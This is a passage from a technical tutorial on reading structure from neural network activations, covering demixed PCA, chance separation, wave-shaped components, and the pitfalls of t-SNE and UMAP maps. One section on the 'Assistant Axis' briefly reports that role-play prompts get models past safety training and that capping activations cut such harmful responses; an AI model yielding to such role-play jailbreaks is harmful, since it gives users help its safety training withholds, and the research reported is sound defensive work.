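| B | A | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| B | B | −3 | −5 | −2 |

The centres of the two target categories still differ only in unit 2, where they are 4 apart. But along unit 2 the trials with target A lie at 5 and −1, and those with target B at 1 and −5, so no single cut-off separates them. Subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 removes the influence of the probe item and separates the target categories completely.

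Linear discriminant analysis finds this kind of correction automatically. It chooses the axis on which the category centres are furthest apart relative to the scatter within the categories. For two categories, with *W* as the covariance matrix within them, the axis is:

*w* = *W*⁻¹(*g*_A − *g*_B)

Multiplying by the inverse of *W* reduces the weight of directions in which items of the same category vary a lot. Here the resulting axis is unit 2 minus unit 1, after the analyst adds a small constant to the diagonal of *W* to make it invertible. With more than two categories, the method gives several axes, at most one fewer than the number of categories.

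Neuroscientists developed demixed PCA for data in which several attributes vary at once. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, start from the fact that PCA compresses the data and then rebuilds them as accurately as possible. With one column of *X* per condition, *D* as the matrix that compresses and *F* as the matrix that rebuilds, PCA minimises:

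‖*X* − *FDX*‖²

Demixed PCA first averages out the other attributes, which leaves a part *X*ₛ that varies only with the attribute of interest. It then minimises:

‖*X*ₛ − *F*ₛ*D*ₛ*X*‖²

Demixed PCA reconstructs the averaged data from the full data, so any influence of another attribute that passes through *D*ₛ adds to the error. In the modified example, averaging over the probe items leaves a target effect of ±2 in unit 2. Subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 is the best way to read out this effect, but the best reconstruction is along unit 2 alone. Demixed PCA can use a different axis for each step, whereas PCA uses the same axis for both.

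Kobak and colleagues applied demixed PCA to recordings from 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations three seconds apart and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. After averaging over trials, about 90% of the variance followed the time course of the trial, regardless of the vibrations or the decision. Only about 10% reflected what the monkeys had to remember and report. Standard PCA components mixed time, vibration and decision. Demixed PCA separated them and captured almost as much variance with the same number of components.

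The neurons also encoded the first vibration along different axes at different times in the trial, so an axis fitted to activity from when the monkey felt the vibration would have missed much of what they encoded during the delay.

An analyst who controls the inputs can instead isolate a factor by changing it while holding the others fixed. Shai and colleagues do this in their vary-one analysis, then run PCA on the resulting activations to find the axes for that factor. In the original four-unit example, changing the probe item from B to A while the target stays at A raises unit 1 by 6. It also raises unit 3 by 2, because the trial becomes a match. With the target fixed at B, the same change lowers unit 3 by 2. Averaging over the targets would cancel these changes in unit 3, but analysing each target separately reveals the interaction between probe and target.

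### Separation by chance

An axis fitted using labels can separate categories that have nothing to do with the activations. If a layer has at least as many units as there are items, there are almost always weights that give every item exactly the value assigned to its label, even if the labels are random, because there is one equation per item and at least as many unknown weights.

The difference of means has the same weakness in a milder form, because the category centres fit some chance variation in every unit and this adds up over many units. For two equal groups with random labels, and units that vary independently and equally, the average scores of the groups on the fitted axis differ by about:

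2 × √(number of units / number of items) standard deviations

With 4,096 units and 100 items, the groups lie almost 13 standard deviations apart, which looks like a perfect separation. With 100 units and 10,000 items, the gap is 0.2 standard deviations. Units in real layers are correlated, so the gap is usually smaller than the formula gives.

As with shares of variance, the remedy is to fit the axis on some items and plot others. Random labels then produce no gap between the groups on average. PCA doesn't use labels, but an analyst who searches dozens of components for one that correlates with an attribute can still find a chance match, and should check it on new items.

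### Training order in a language model

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used held-out items to test whether a language model's activations encode when it learned something. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases, divided the aliases into six sets and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one set after another. They then asked the model a new type of question about each alias and recorded its activations.

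Linear decoders fitted on 80% of the aliases distinguished first-stage from last-stage aliases in the other 20% with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled. Yet the two stages overlapped substantially in a plot of the individual activations. A decoder can combine weak differences along many directions, most of which a two-dimensional plot leaves out. An attribute that isn't visible on the top two components may therefore still be easy to decode.

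The order became visible when the researchers averaged the activations for each stage and projected the six averages onto an axis from the first stage to the last. Such an axis is likely to put those two stages at opposite ends whatever the activations encode, so the correct order of the four stages between them is better evidence. The researchers computed the axis from two training runs, and the order also held in two others. The averages lay roughly on a straight line in this plot but not in the full space, and another projection showed a slight curve.

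The signal also persisted when Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 passes through all six sets mixed together, although distinguishing the sets no longer had any obvious use. The decoders' accuracy fell only to about 63%. The researchers suggest that training doesn't remove distinctions that do no harm.

### The Assistant Axis

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant but can also play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA and a difference of means to study these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They used five versions of each instruction, so each model gave 1,200 responses per role.

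A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for the full and partial responses, so a role could supply two vectors. After discarding vectors based on too few responses, they had 377 to 463 per model. Explaining 70% of the variance in these vectors took 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

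The components of this "persona space" explained only 19.4–33.6% of the variance in 18,777 responses from ordinary chats. This is lower than their share of the variance between roles because the role vectors, like the averages of Guiomar and colleagues, leave out most of the variation between individual responses. Ordinary chats differ in topic, wording and grammar, while the model mostly plays the same assistant. So the fact that a few components explain 70% of the variance between roles doesn't mean that a few directions describe most of what the model encodes.

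The first component had a similar meaning in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and reviewer lay at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lay at the other. The model's default assistant was close to the first end, but fell in the middle range of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the fully played roles. In each model's middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component, so the two directions were less than 45° apart.

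The Assistant Axis and the first component were about equally effective at changing the models' behaviour. The researchers still recommend the difference of means for other models, because the first component might not separate the assistant from other characters. PCA found the right axis here partly because the researchers had chosen items that differed mainly in role.

Moving the activations away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis made the models more willing to adopt other identities. In Qwen and Llama, the researchers also set a minimum level along the axis and raised the activations to it whenever they fell below. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to get around the models' safety training, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. A direction that explains a modest share of the variance in activations during ordinary chats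 can have a large effect on behaviour.

The axis also depends on the language of the items. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed it for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish (about 24° apart) to 0.378 for Swahili (about 68°). Sampling noise explains little of this, since the axes from two separate runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Pushing activations away from the assistant end produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often, on average, with a language's own axis than with the English one.

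### Wave-shaped components

Data that change smoothly tend to produce wave-shaped principal components, whatever the data are about. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for random walks, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. For a long walk of *n* steps in a space with many more dimensions, the score of step *t* on component *k* is proportional to:

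cos(π*kt*/*n*)

The first component falls steadily from one end of the walk to the other, the second goes down and comes back up, and each further component adds another half-wave. The share of the variance along component *k* is:

6 / (π²*k*²)

This gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A random process can therefore produce a plot that keeps 76% of the variance and shows an arch. The arch is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Biologists see a similar pattern in gene expression data, and *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* also traces it to wave-shaped components.

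The waves arise because neighbouring steps have similar positions and distant steps don't. A slow change from one end to the other captures the most variance. The scores on the next component must be uncorrelated with the first, so the slowest remaining pattern goes down and comes back. An analyst could easily mistake the turning point for a change in what the network is doing. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns of this in an analysis of how transformers change during training. The paper accepts the trend in its own plot only because the transformers' errors on unfamiliar inputs showed a matching trend. Plots that follow activations from round to round, like those of Guiomar and colleagues, need the same kind of independent support.

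Small differences in timing can also create extra components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, the later journal version of the work by Kobak and colleagues, considers neurons that all carry one signal *z*(*t*) but with slightly different delays. For neuron *i*, with strength *a*ᵢ and time shift τᵢ, the response is approximately:

*a*ᵢ*z*(*t*) + *a*ᵢτᵢ*z*′(*t*)

The second term follows the signal's rate of change, *z*′(*t*), so PCA gives a second component even though the neurons encode only one signal. Neurons in such experiments often come from different recording sessions, which makes slight time shifts unavoidable.

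Waves can also come from a real regularity in the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. It proved that word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, must then have wave-shaped components. The first two are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year, so they place the months on a circle. Further pairs complete two or more cycles. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

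In these cases the order of the months or years is real. The components all encode position on the same scale, with the later ones adding finer detail, so each wave is not a separate attribute. Including the later components let a linear decoder recover the year more precisely, although they explain less of the variance.

In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) tested what a high-variance component and the curved remainder each contribute. They trained a small attention model to read a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000 and report the largest so far. The model learned a 128-dimensional vector for each number. The first principal component of these vectors explained 70% of the variance, and scores along it rose almost steadily with the number.

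The researchers then replaced part of a number's vector with the same part from a larger number. When they replaced only the first component, the model kept choosing the original token after a larger number had appeared, at 40% of the positions where this could happen. It almost never reported the larger number the component came from. When they replaced everything except the first component, the model reported that larger number 92% of the time, but rarely changed which token it chose. To do the task, the model needed both the first component, which held 70% of the variance and mainly served to compare numbers, and the remaining 30%, which mainly served to identify the chosen number.

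PCA also identified the axis the model uses to compare numbers better than a linear decoder trained with labels. The decoder predicted the numbers' values from their vectors with an R² of 0.981, but its axis was about 78° from the first component. The difference between the average vectors of large and small numbers pointed almost the same way as the first component. An axis that predicts an attribute accurately can therefore be far from the one the model uses for a particular operation.

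## Nonlinear maps with t-SNE and UMAP

A nonlinear map places each item in a plane, aiming to put items with similar activation vectors close together. The two most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, prioritise preserving each item's nearest neighbours over representing larger distances accurately. They can therefore separate groups that overlap on the leading principal components, including groups that differ only in a low-variance attribute. But the map doesn't show how much of the activation variance lies between the groups.

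### How t-SNE works

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. It starts by converting the distances between activation vectors into probabilities. With *d*ᵢⱼ the distance between items *i* and *j*, the probability that *i* would pick *j* as its neighbour is:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

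The sum runs over all items except *i*. The width σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If two items lie at distances 1 and 3 from item *i*, the nearer one is 55 times as probable when σᵢ is 1, but only 2.7 times as probable when σᵢ is 2.

The analyst sets these widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each item. If an item gave equal probability to 30 others and none to the rest, its perplexity would be 30. The algorithm adjusts each item's width until all items have the chosen perplexity, so widths are small where items are crowded and large where they are sparse. It then averages the two directions for each pair, with *n* the number of items:

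*P*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

For the map, t-SNE uses a different formula, in which *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two points in the plane:

*Q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *r*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

t-SNE measures the similarity of points in the map with a t-distribution, whose heavy tails fall slowly at large distances. Hundreds of activation vectors can all be the same distance from each other, but at most three points in a plane can. The heavy tails make up for this lack of room by letting the map spread moderately distant items far apart, which leaves space for close neighbours.

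Finally, the algorithm moves the points to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

mismatch = Σ *P*ᵢⱼ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *Q*ᵢⱼ)

Separating true neighbours on the map raises this sum much more than putting two unrelated items together does. In effect, neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. Most programs multiply the attraction, often by 12, during an early phase called early exaggeration, which helps clusters form. The final map depends on the starting positions because the sum has many local minima.

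In the four-unit example, trials of the same kind differ only in the noise in unit 4, and trials of different kinds are at a squared distance of at least 20. With 1,000 trials and a perplexity of 30, a typical trial's neighbours are all of its own kind, so the map should show four groups. Each group contains only matching or only non-matching trials, whereas the first two principal components mix the two. However, the map doesn't show that the network has computed whether a trial is matching, because the categories of the probe and target items would produce the same four groups without unit 3.

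### How UMAP differs

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), published in 2018, links each item to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, weights these links, and looks for positions in the plane that reproduce the weights. It differs from t-SNE mainly in attracting neighbours more strongly, which makes clusters tighter and further apart (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*). Other differences, such as how the methods weight the links, matter little.

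De Bodt and colleagues used t-SNE and UMAP to map 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers from a language model. UMAP separated broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones, such as individual countries. A tighter cluster on a UMAP map is therefore not evidence of a stronger distinction in the activations.

### No variance explained

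A principal component is a direction in the space of activations, so the variance along it is part of the total variance. The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map don't correspond to directions in that space, and they are arbitrary because rotating the map doesn't change how well it fits the activations. An analyst could calculate how much of the variance in the map positions a label explains, but that percentage would apply only to the map, not to the layer's activations.

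Distances on the map are also unreliable. Suppose again that two items lie at distances 1 and 3 from item *i*, and that the map puts the nearer one at distance 1. To reproduce the ratio of probabilities exactly, the other would have to be at distance 10.4 if σᵢ is 1, or 2.1 if σᵢ is 2. A real map has to compromise between all the pairs, which distorts the distances further. And if two clusters are far apart in the activations, the probabilities linking them are practically zero whether the gap is ten or a hundred times the size of a cluster, so the map doesn't preserve the size of the gap.

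*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters, even with methods that don't preserve them. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They conclude that both methods are suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but not for judging how far apart clusters are, how dense they are or how cleanly labelled classes separate. Many of the papers used them for the unsuitable purposes, and over 40% gave no reason for their choice of method.

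### Real clusters and exaggerated ones

Arora, Hu and Kothari proved in 2018 that t-SNE finds roughly spherical, well-separated clusters, and Linderman and Steinerberger proved in 2019 that such clusters contract exponentially fast on the map. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, note that both results concern the early exaggeration phase and assume that the attraction is multiplied by a factor proportional to the number of items. In practice, the factor is usually 12 and hundreds of steps follow this phase, so the guarantees don't strictly apply.

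The converse, that clusters on the map imply well-separated clusters in the data, is false, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025). They measured separation with the silhouette score. For one item, let *a* be its average distance to the other items in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. Its score is:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

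The score for a dataset is the average over all items. It is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, close to 0 when they are barely separate, and negative when items are closer to another cluster than to their own.

If every distance is 1 within clusters and 3 between them, the score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 = 10.05 and √109 = 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04. The t-SNE map stays the same, because the extra 100 multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in *p*(*j*|*i*) by the same factor, exp(−100/2σᵢ²), which cancels.

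| | Original data | 100 added to squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within clusters | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Variance explained by the cluster (two large, equal clusters) | 80% | 4% |
| Possible t-SNE maps | the same | the same |

The last two rows show that a map can't measure an attribute's share of the variance, because an attribute that explains 80% of the variance and one that explains 4% can produce identical maps.

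We can construct data like those in the right-hand column by giving each item an extra unit, with an activation of 7.07 for that item and 0 for all others. Any two items then differ by 7.07 in two extra units, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Independent noise spread over many units has nearly the same effect, so t-SNE can find clusters that are barely visible in the raw distances because of noise. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. They drew items from two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the map looked much the same throughout, although the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew.

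The general theorem covers any dataset with a defined silhouette score. For any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose score is that fraction of the original's and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor dataset from a dataset of 2,638 cells. It kept the order of the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours, but its clusters were much less separate. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, though it arranged them differently.

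In this case the grouping is real and only its strength is misleading. When all distances are almost equal, the grouping itself can depend on tiny differences. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and obtained very different maps. They also proved that every map t-SNE can produce can come from some almost equidistant dataset. High-dimensional data are often close to equidistant.

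Analysts often reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components before running t-SNE. With this step, adding the same constant to every squared distance between the original activations no longer leaves the map exactly unchanged. But in tests by Bergam and colleagues, data with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

### Outliers and added points

A t-SNE map also can't show how extreme an outlier is. An isolated item's probabilities still add up to 1, so its point is always attracted to the others. If the point moved too far away, this attraction would exceed the repulsion and pull it back. Bergam and colleagues proved that, with many items, the gap between one point and all the rest can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is less than 1). In their tests, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter.

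In their test on financial data with 5,000 ordinary cases and 50 fraudulent ones, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent cases with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless rate t-SNE and UMAP as good at revealing outliers, citing an experiment in which people identified outliers more accurately on such maps than on PCA plots. The theorem limits how far away an outlier can appear, so an outlier could still be visible but look less extreme than it is. The fraud example shows that outliers can also become indistinguishable from the other points.

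Adding one item to a dataset can distort a t-SNE map more than many outliers can. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 items from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one item at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the map, but the PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, two random items are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the average, so the added item became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. The effect persisted with 5,000 items. UMAP was less sensitive to one such item, but several could distort its clusters.

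The researchers also tested vectors that the language model RoBERTa produced for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 of these central points halved the silhouette score of the articles on the map, whereas adding 1,100 distant outliers did not reduce it. A map without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the activations have no clusters.

### What a plane can't hold

Some errors are unavoidable in two dimensions, whatever the algorithm. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) represented a dataset as a graph that links neighbouring items. They asked how many dimensions a map needs to keep linked items close and unlinked items further apart. For almost all graphs, this number grows with the logarithm of the number of items, even if the map can use curved spaces and the two sets of distances can overlap somewhat.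 The same growth is typical of graphs with clear clusters.

Ordinary flat space, with no overlap allowed, requires far more dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues cite a 1989 result that almost all graphs of *n* items need at least *n*/15 dimensions, or 667 for 10,000 items. But neighbour graphs of real data are much sparser than most graphs, in which about half of all pairs are linked. If every item has the same small number of neighbours, a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of *n* is enough. Activations may also have structure that makes them easier to map than a typical graph. The proof rules out a general guarantee for two-dimensional maps, but a particular map may still be accurate.

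Li and Mossel examined what t-SNE does with data that don't fit in a plane. If all items are equidistant, every *P*ᵢⱼ is the same, and the only way to make every *Q*ᵢⱼ the same for more than three points in a plane is to put them all in one place. They proved that t-SNE also squeezes random points from a high-dimensional sphere together when all the widths σᵢ are equal: the map with the smallest mismatch puts almost all of them in a tiny region. Software normally rescales a plot to fill the screen, so an analyst might not notice this.

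This seems to conflict with the results from 2018 and 2019, so Li and Mossel tested the conflict by removing a thin band around the sphere's equator. This leaves two caps, which the earlier theory suggests t-SNE should separate, although the new theorem still applies. In their numerical examples, t-SNE mostly behaved as both results predict. The whole map was small, but the caps were separate on closer inspection. Within each cap, most points had neighbours that were not close to them in the original data, so a map can show the clusters correctly and still mislead an analyst about which points are similar.

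### Maps of trained networks

t-SNE reduces the advantage of high-variance attributes but does not remove it. Lampinen and colleagues made t-SNE maps of the networks whose principal components they had plotted, with one hard attribute and up to four easy ones. With only a few easy attributes, the maps also formed separate clusters for the values of the hard attribute, and these were clearer than in the leading principal components. With four easy attributes, the easy ones still formed very clear clusters, but an analyst would have struggled to notice the hard one without labels on the points. Five attributes with two values each have 32 combinations, and an unlabelled map does not show which pairs of clusters differ only in the hard attribute.

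It is risky to draw conclusions from the absence of clusters on a map. For example, Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2024), in *Flexibility in conceptual combinations*, trained a network with 30 hidden units to predict how dark people consider things like "light paint" or "dark charcoal" to be. The items combined 45 nouns with the adjectives "dark", "light" and "neutral". On a t-SNE map of the hidden activations, the light and dark items formed two clusters. The researchers found no clusters based on the noun, and took this as further evidence that the network's representations are organised mainly by adjective.

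The network's predictions depended strongly on the noun. For combinations not seen in training, its predictions had an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.00 for a simple model that used only the adjective. Noun clusters were unlikely to appear, whatever the activations encoded. Each noun occurs in only three items, so at any perplexity above 2 an item's neighbours must include items with other nouns. If the units encode how dark the noun is, the nouns would form a gradient instead of clusters.

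Carter and colleagues also had evidence for their conclusion from training, where the network at first predicted darkness from the adjective alone and only later took the noun into account. The adjective may well explain most of the variance, as attributes learned early often do, but establishing this requires measuring how much variance the adjective and the noun each explain in all 30 units. Even then, the raw shares would not be comparable, because with 135 items the three adjectives would explain 1.5% of the variance by chance and the 45 nouns 33%.

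Maps of language models are more convincing when a second method shows the same pattern. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded what each layer's attention block and multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately, add to the residual stream in GPT-2 and LLaMa. In the middle layers, the outputs of the two kinds of block occupied distinct regions on both UMAP maps and PCA plots.

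Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP on 100,000 vectors and displayed a different 500,000. The separation appeared every time they repeated the procedure, but other details were less stable. In three of six maps of LLaMa, stray points squeezed the rest into a smaller area. They used only PCA to study how activations change with a token's position in the text, because UMAP doesn't preserve geometric shapes. The PCA plots showed the helix that GPT-2's position vectors form.

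### The case for exploratory use

de Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 researchers that includes one of UMAP's creators, defend these maps as tools for finding hypotheses that other methods should then test. A map can reveal something that nobody thought to look for. In their own work, maps have exposed clusters of retracted papers, mislabelled items and duplicates. Published maps also let readers examine data that they would rarely download.

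They argue that critics judge maps more harshly than clustering algorithms, which also involve subjective choices and arguably distort the data more by forcing every item into a group. PCA plots can also leave out a lot. In the Wikipedia data, the first two components explained only 6.6% of the variance and showed no useful structure, while the clusters on the t-SNE and UMAP maps corresponded to recognisable topics. Across four datasets, t-SNE best preserved local neighbourhoods, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method designed to preserve all distances, best preserved the overall layout.

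The same comparison shows that t-SNE and UMAP are a poor choice for data that vary continuously. In data on developing brain tissue, they split a continuous process into clusters. On maps of human genetic data, people with ancestry from two continents can appear inside one cluster instead of between two. The methods could misplace an item with an intermediate activation vector in the same way.

### Checks

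Running t-SNE or UMAP with several random seeds and several values of perplexity or number of neighbours shows which features of a map depend on those choices. Starting from the first two principal components instead of random positions also makes the overall layout more informative. Jeon and colleagues found that almost none of the papers they reviewed reported such settings, so readers could not judge how stable the maps were. But stable maps can still be misleading. In the worked example with 100 added to the squared distances, the weakly clustered data have the same possible maps as the original data at every perplexity, so repeated runs would not reveal the difference.

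According to *DRtool* (2025), t-SNE and UMAP often produce clusters from data that have none, so a map of artificial data without the suspected structure provides a baseline. One way to make such data is to shuffle each unit's activations separately, as in parallel analysis, but a unit that takes only two values still splits the shuffled data into two groups. In the four-unit example, the shuffled data would form eight groups instead of four, because the sign of unit 3 would no longer depend on units 1 and 2. A random cloud of points with the same variances and correlations as the activations, like those Abrahao used to test clusters of tokens, does not have such groups. If its map looks as clustered as the map of the activations, the clusters are not evidence of categories.

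The most important check is to return to the full activations. *DRtool* examines clusters using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items in the original space. *Exploring dimension-reduced embeddings with Sleepwalk* (2020) presents a tool that shows how faithfully each part of a map represents the original neighbourhoods. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises against accepting findings from UMAP without experimental confirmation.

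An analyst can also calculate the silhouette score and the variance explained from all the units, and both measures distinguish the two datasets in the worked example. The labels should come from outside the map, for the same reason that shuffling is not a fair test of k-means clusters. De Bodt and colleagues warn against using clusters found on a map in later analysis.

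## Reading category structure from probe and target items

An analyst can also look for categories in the full activations, without drawing a map. The analyst records the activation vectors of target items whose categories are known, then presents new probe items and checks which targets or categories their vectors resemble. The analyst can compare each probe with a category's average, with individual targets or with a cluster of targets, and these comparisons can give opposite answers about the same attribute.

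### Nearest centres and nearest neighbours

Nearest-centre assignment puts a probe item in the category with the closest centre. With two categories, the boundary runs halfway between the centres, at right angles to the line joining them. The method is therefore a linear decoder that uses the difference of means as its axis. It suits round categories with a similar spread. Suppose category A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, while B has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The method assigns a probe item at 4 to A, because A's centre is closer. But the item is 4 standard deviations from A's centre and only 1.2 from B's, so it probably belongs to B. If a category consists of two separate clusters, its centre may lie in an empty region between them.

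Nearest-neighbour assignment compares the probe item with individual targets and gives it the most common category among the closest few. Categories can then have any shape, as long as nearby items tend to share a category. But every probe item needs close neighbours, which can require many targets. The method is also more sensitive to noise than comparing the probe item with category centres, because noise in every unit affects which target is closest, whereas averaging removes most of the noise from a centre.

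As with axes fitted using labels, the probe items must be new. If labels are random and each category has five items, an item used to compute the centres has an expected squared distance of 0.8 times the total variance from its own category's centre and 1.2 times from another's. In a layer with many independent units, this gap is enough to assign every item to its randomly assigned category.

### The distance matrix

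A distance matrix lists the distance between every pair of items. Analysts usually sort it by category and look for blocks of small distances along the diagonal, assuming that items in the same category are closer to each other than to other items.

In the four-unit example, each activation vector belongs to a trial with its own pair of items, so the analyst compares trials. Two trials with different probe categories differ by 6 in unit 1, which adds 36 to their squared distance. A difference in target category adds 16, and a difference in match adds 4. The noise in unit 4 adds 12 on average. Averaging over all pairs of trials gives:

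| Grouping | Mean squared distance within | Mean squared distance between | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe item's category | 22 | 58 | 45% |
| Target item's category | 32 | 48 | 20% |
| Match | 38 | 42 | 5% |

For two equally common categories, the last column follows from the other two:

share of variance = (between − within) / (between + within)

An attribute's blocks in a distance matrix are clearer when the attribute accounts for a larger share of the variance. The blocks for match are hard to see because a difference in match changes the squared distance between two trials by only 4, while these distances range from almost 0 to well over 52.

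Yet the nearest match centre gives the right answer on every trial, because the two centres differ only on unit 3. If *u* is the noise in unit 4, a matching trial has a squared distance of 9 + 4 + 0 + *u*² from the match centre and 9 + 4 + 4 + *u*² from the mismatch centre. Units 1, 2 and 4 add the same amount to both, so they can't affect which centre is closer, however much they vary. They do affect the distances between pairs of trials in a distance matrix, because the differences in these units vary from pair to pair.

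Nearest neighbours can predict match value correctly or incorrectly, depending on whether the analyst averages the trials first. With 250 separate trials of each kind, a probe trial's closest neighbours are of its own kind, as on the t-SNE map, so they share its match value. Averaging the trials of each kind leaves only four vectors. The closest vector to each one has the same probe category but the other target category, and therefore the opposite match value.

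### Hierarchical clustering

Hierarchical clustering turns a distance matrix into a tree. The algorithm starts with every item as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The analyst can define the distance between two clusters by their closest members, their furthest members or the average over all pairs. Using the closest members can link distinct groups through a few items that lie between them.

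The algorithm first merges the four average vectors into two pairs that share a probe category, at a squared distance of 20. It then joins the two pairs at an average squared distance of 46. The resulting tree has one branch for each probe category, each of which splits by target category, and no branch corresponds to match.

The method assumes that categories are nested, and it produces a tree even when they aren't. If two attributes cut across each other, only one can define the main branches, usually the one with the larger effect on distances.

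### Broad categories before narrow ones

Nested categories can emerge in a network because its training data are nested. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties. It has one hidden layer and only linear units. The theory breaks down the correlations between items and properties into separate distinctions, such as animal versus plant, each with a strength *s*. If training starts from tiny weights, the time needed to learn a distinction is about:

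*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

Here ε is the distinction's strength in the network at the start, and τ sets the time scale. Strong distinctions take less time.

Suppose a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. With ε = 0.001, the theory gives:

| Distinction | Strength | Time to learn | Time without a hidden layer | Share of hidden variance | Share of output variance |
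|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 4.3τ | 7.5τ | 46% | 60% |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ | 27% | 20% |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ | 27% | 20% |

For part of training, the network distinguishes animals from plants but gives the canary and the salmon the same activation vector. A network that connects items directly to properties learns all the distinctions at about the same time, so the staged learning comes from the hidden layer.

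Broad distinctions are stronger than finer ones when properties pass down a branching tree and occasionally change along the way, as in evolution. But if categories at an intermediate level, such as birds and fish, have opposite properties, the distinction between them can be the strongest, in which case the network learns it first.

The hidden layer also determines how the network extends new facts. Suppose it learns that item *i* has a new property by adjusting only the output weights. Its output for that property on another item *j* is then:

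(*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / ‖*h*ᵢ‖²

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two items' activation vectors. If the network learns a new fact about the canary before it can distinguish canaries from salmon, it extends the fact fully to the salmon (an output of 1.0) and weakly to the oak (0.21). At the end of training, the outputs are 0.37 and 0.14.

In this theory, variance is a reliable guide to importance. The variance along a distinction is proportional to *s* in the hidden layer and to *s*² in the output, so distinctions rank in the same order in both. But linear networks can't compute attributes like parity, so the theory doesn't cover the hard attribute that took up so little variance in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues.

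### Typicality

People consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a sparrow compared with a penguin. It would be natural to measure typicality by how close an item is to its category's centre, but Saxe and colleagues use its position along the axis of the distinction:

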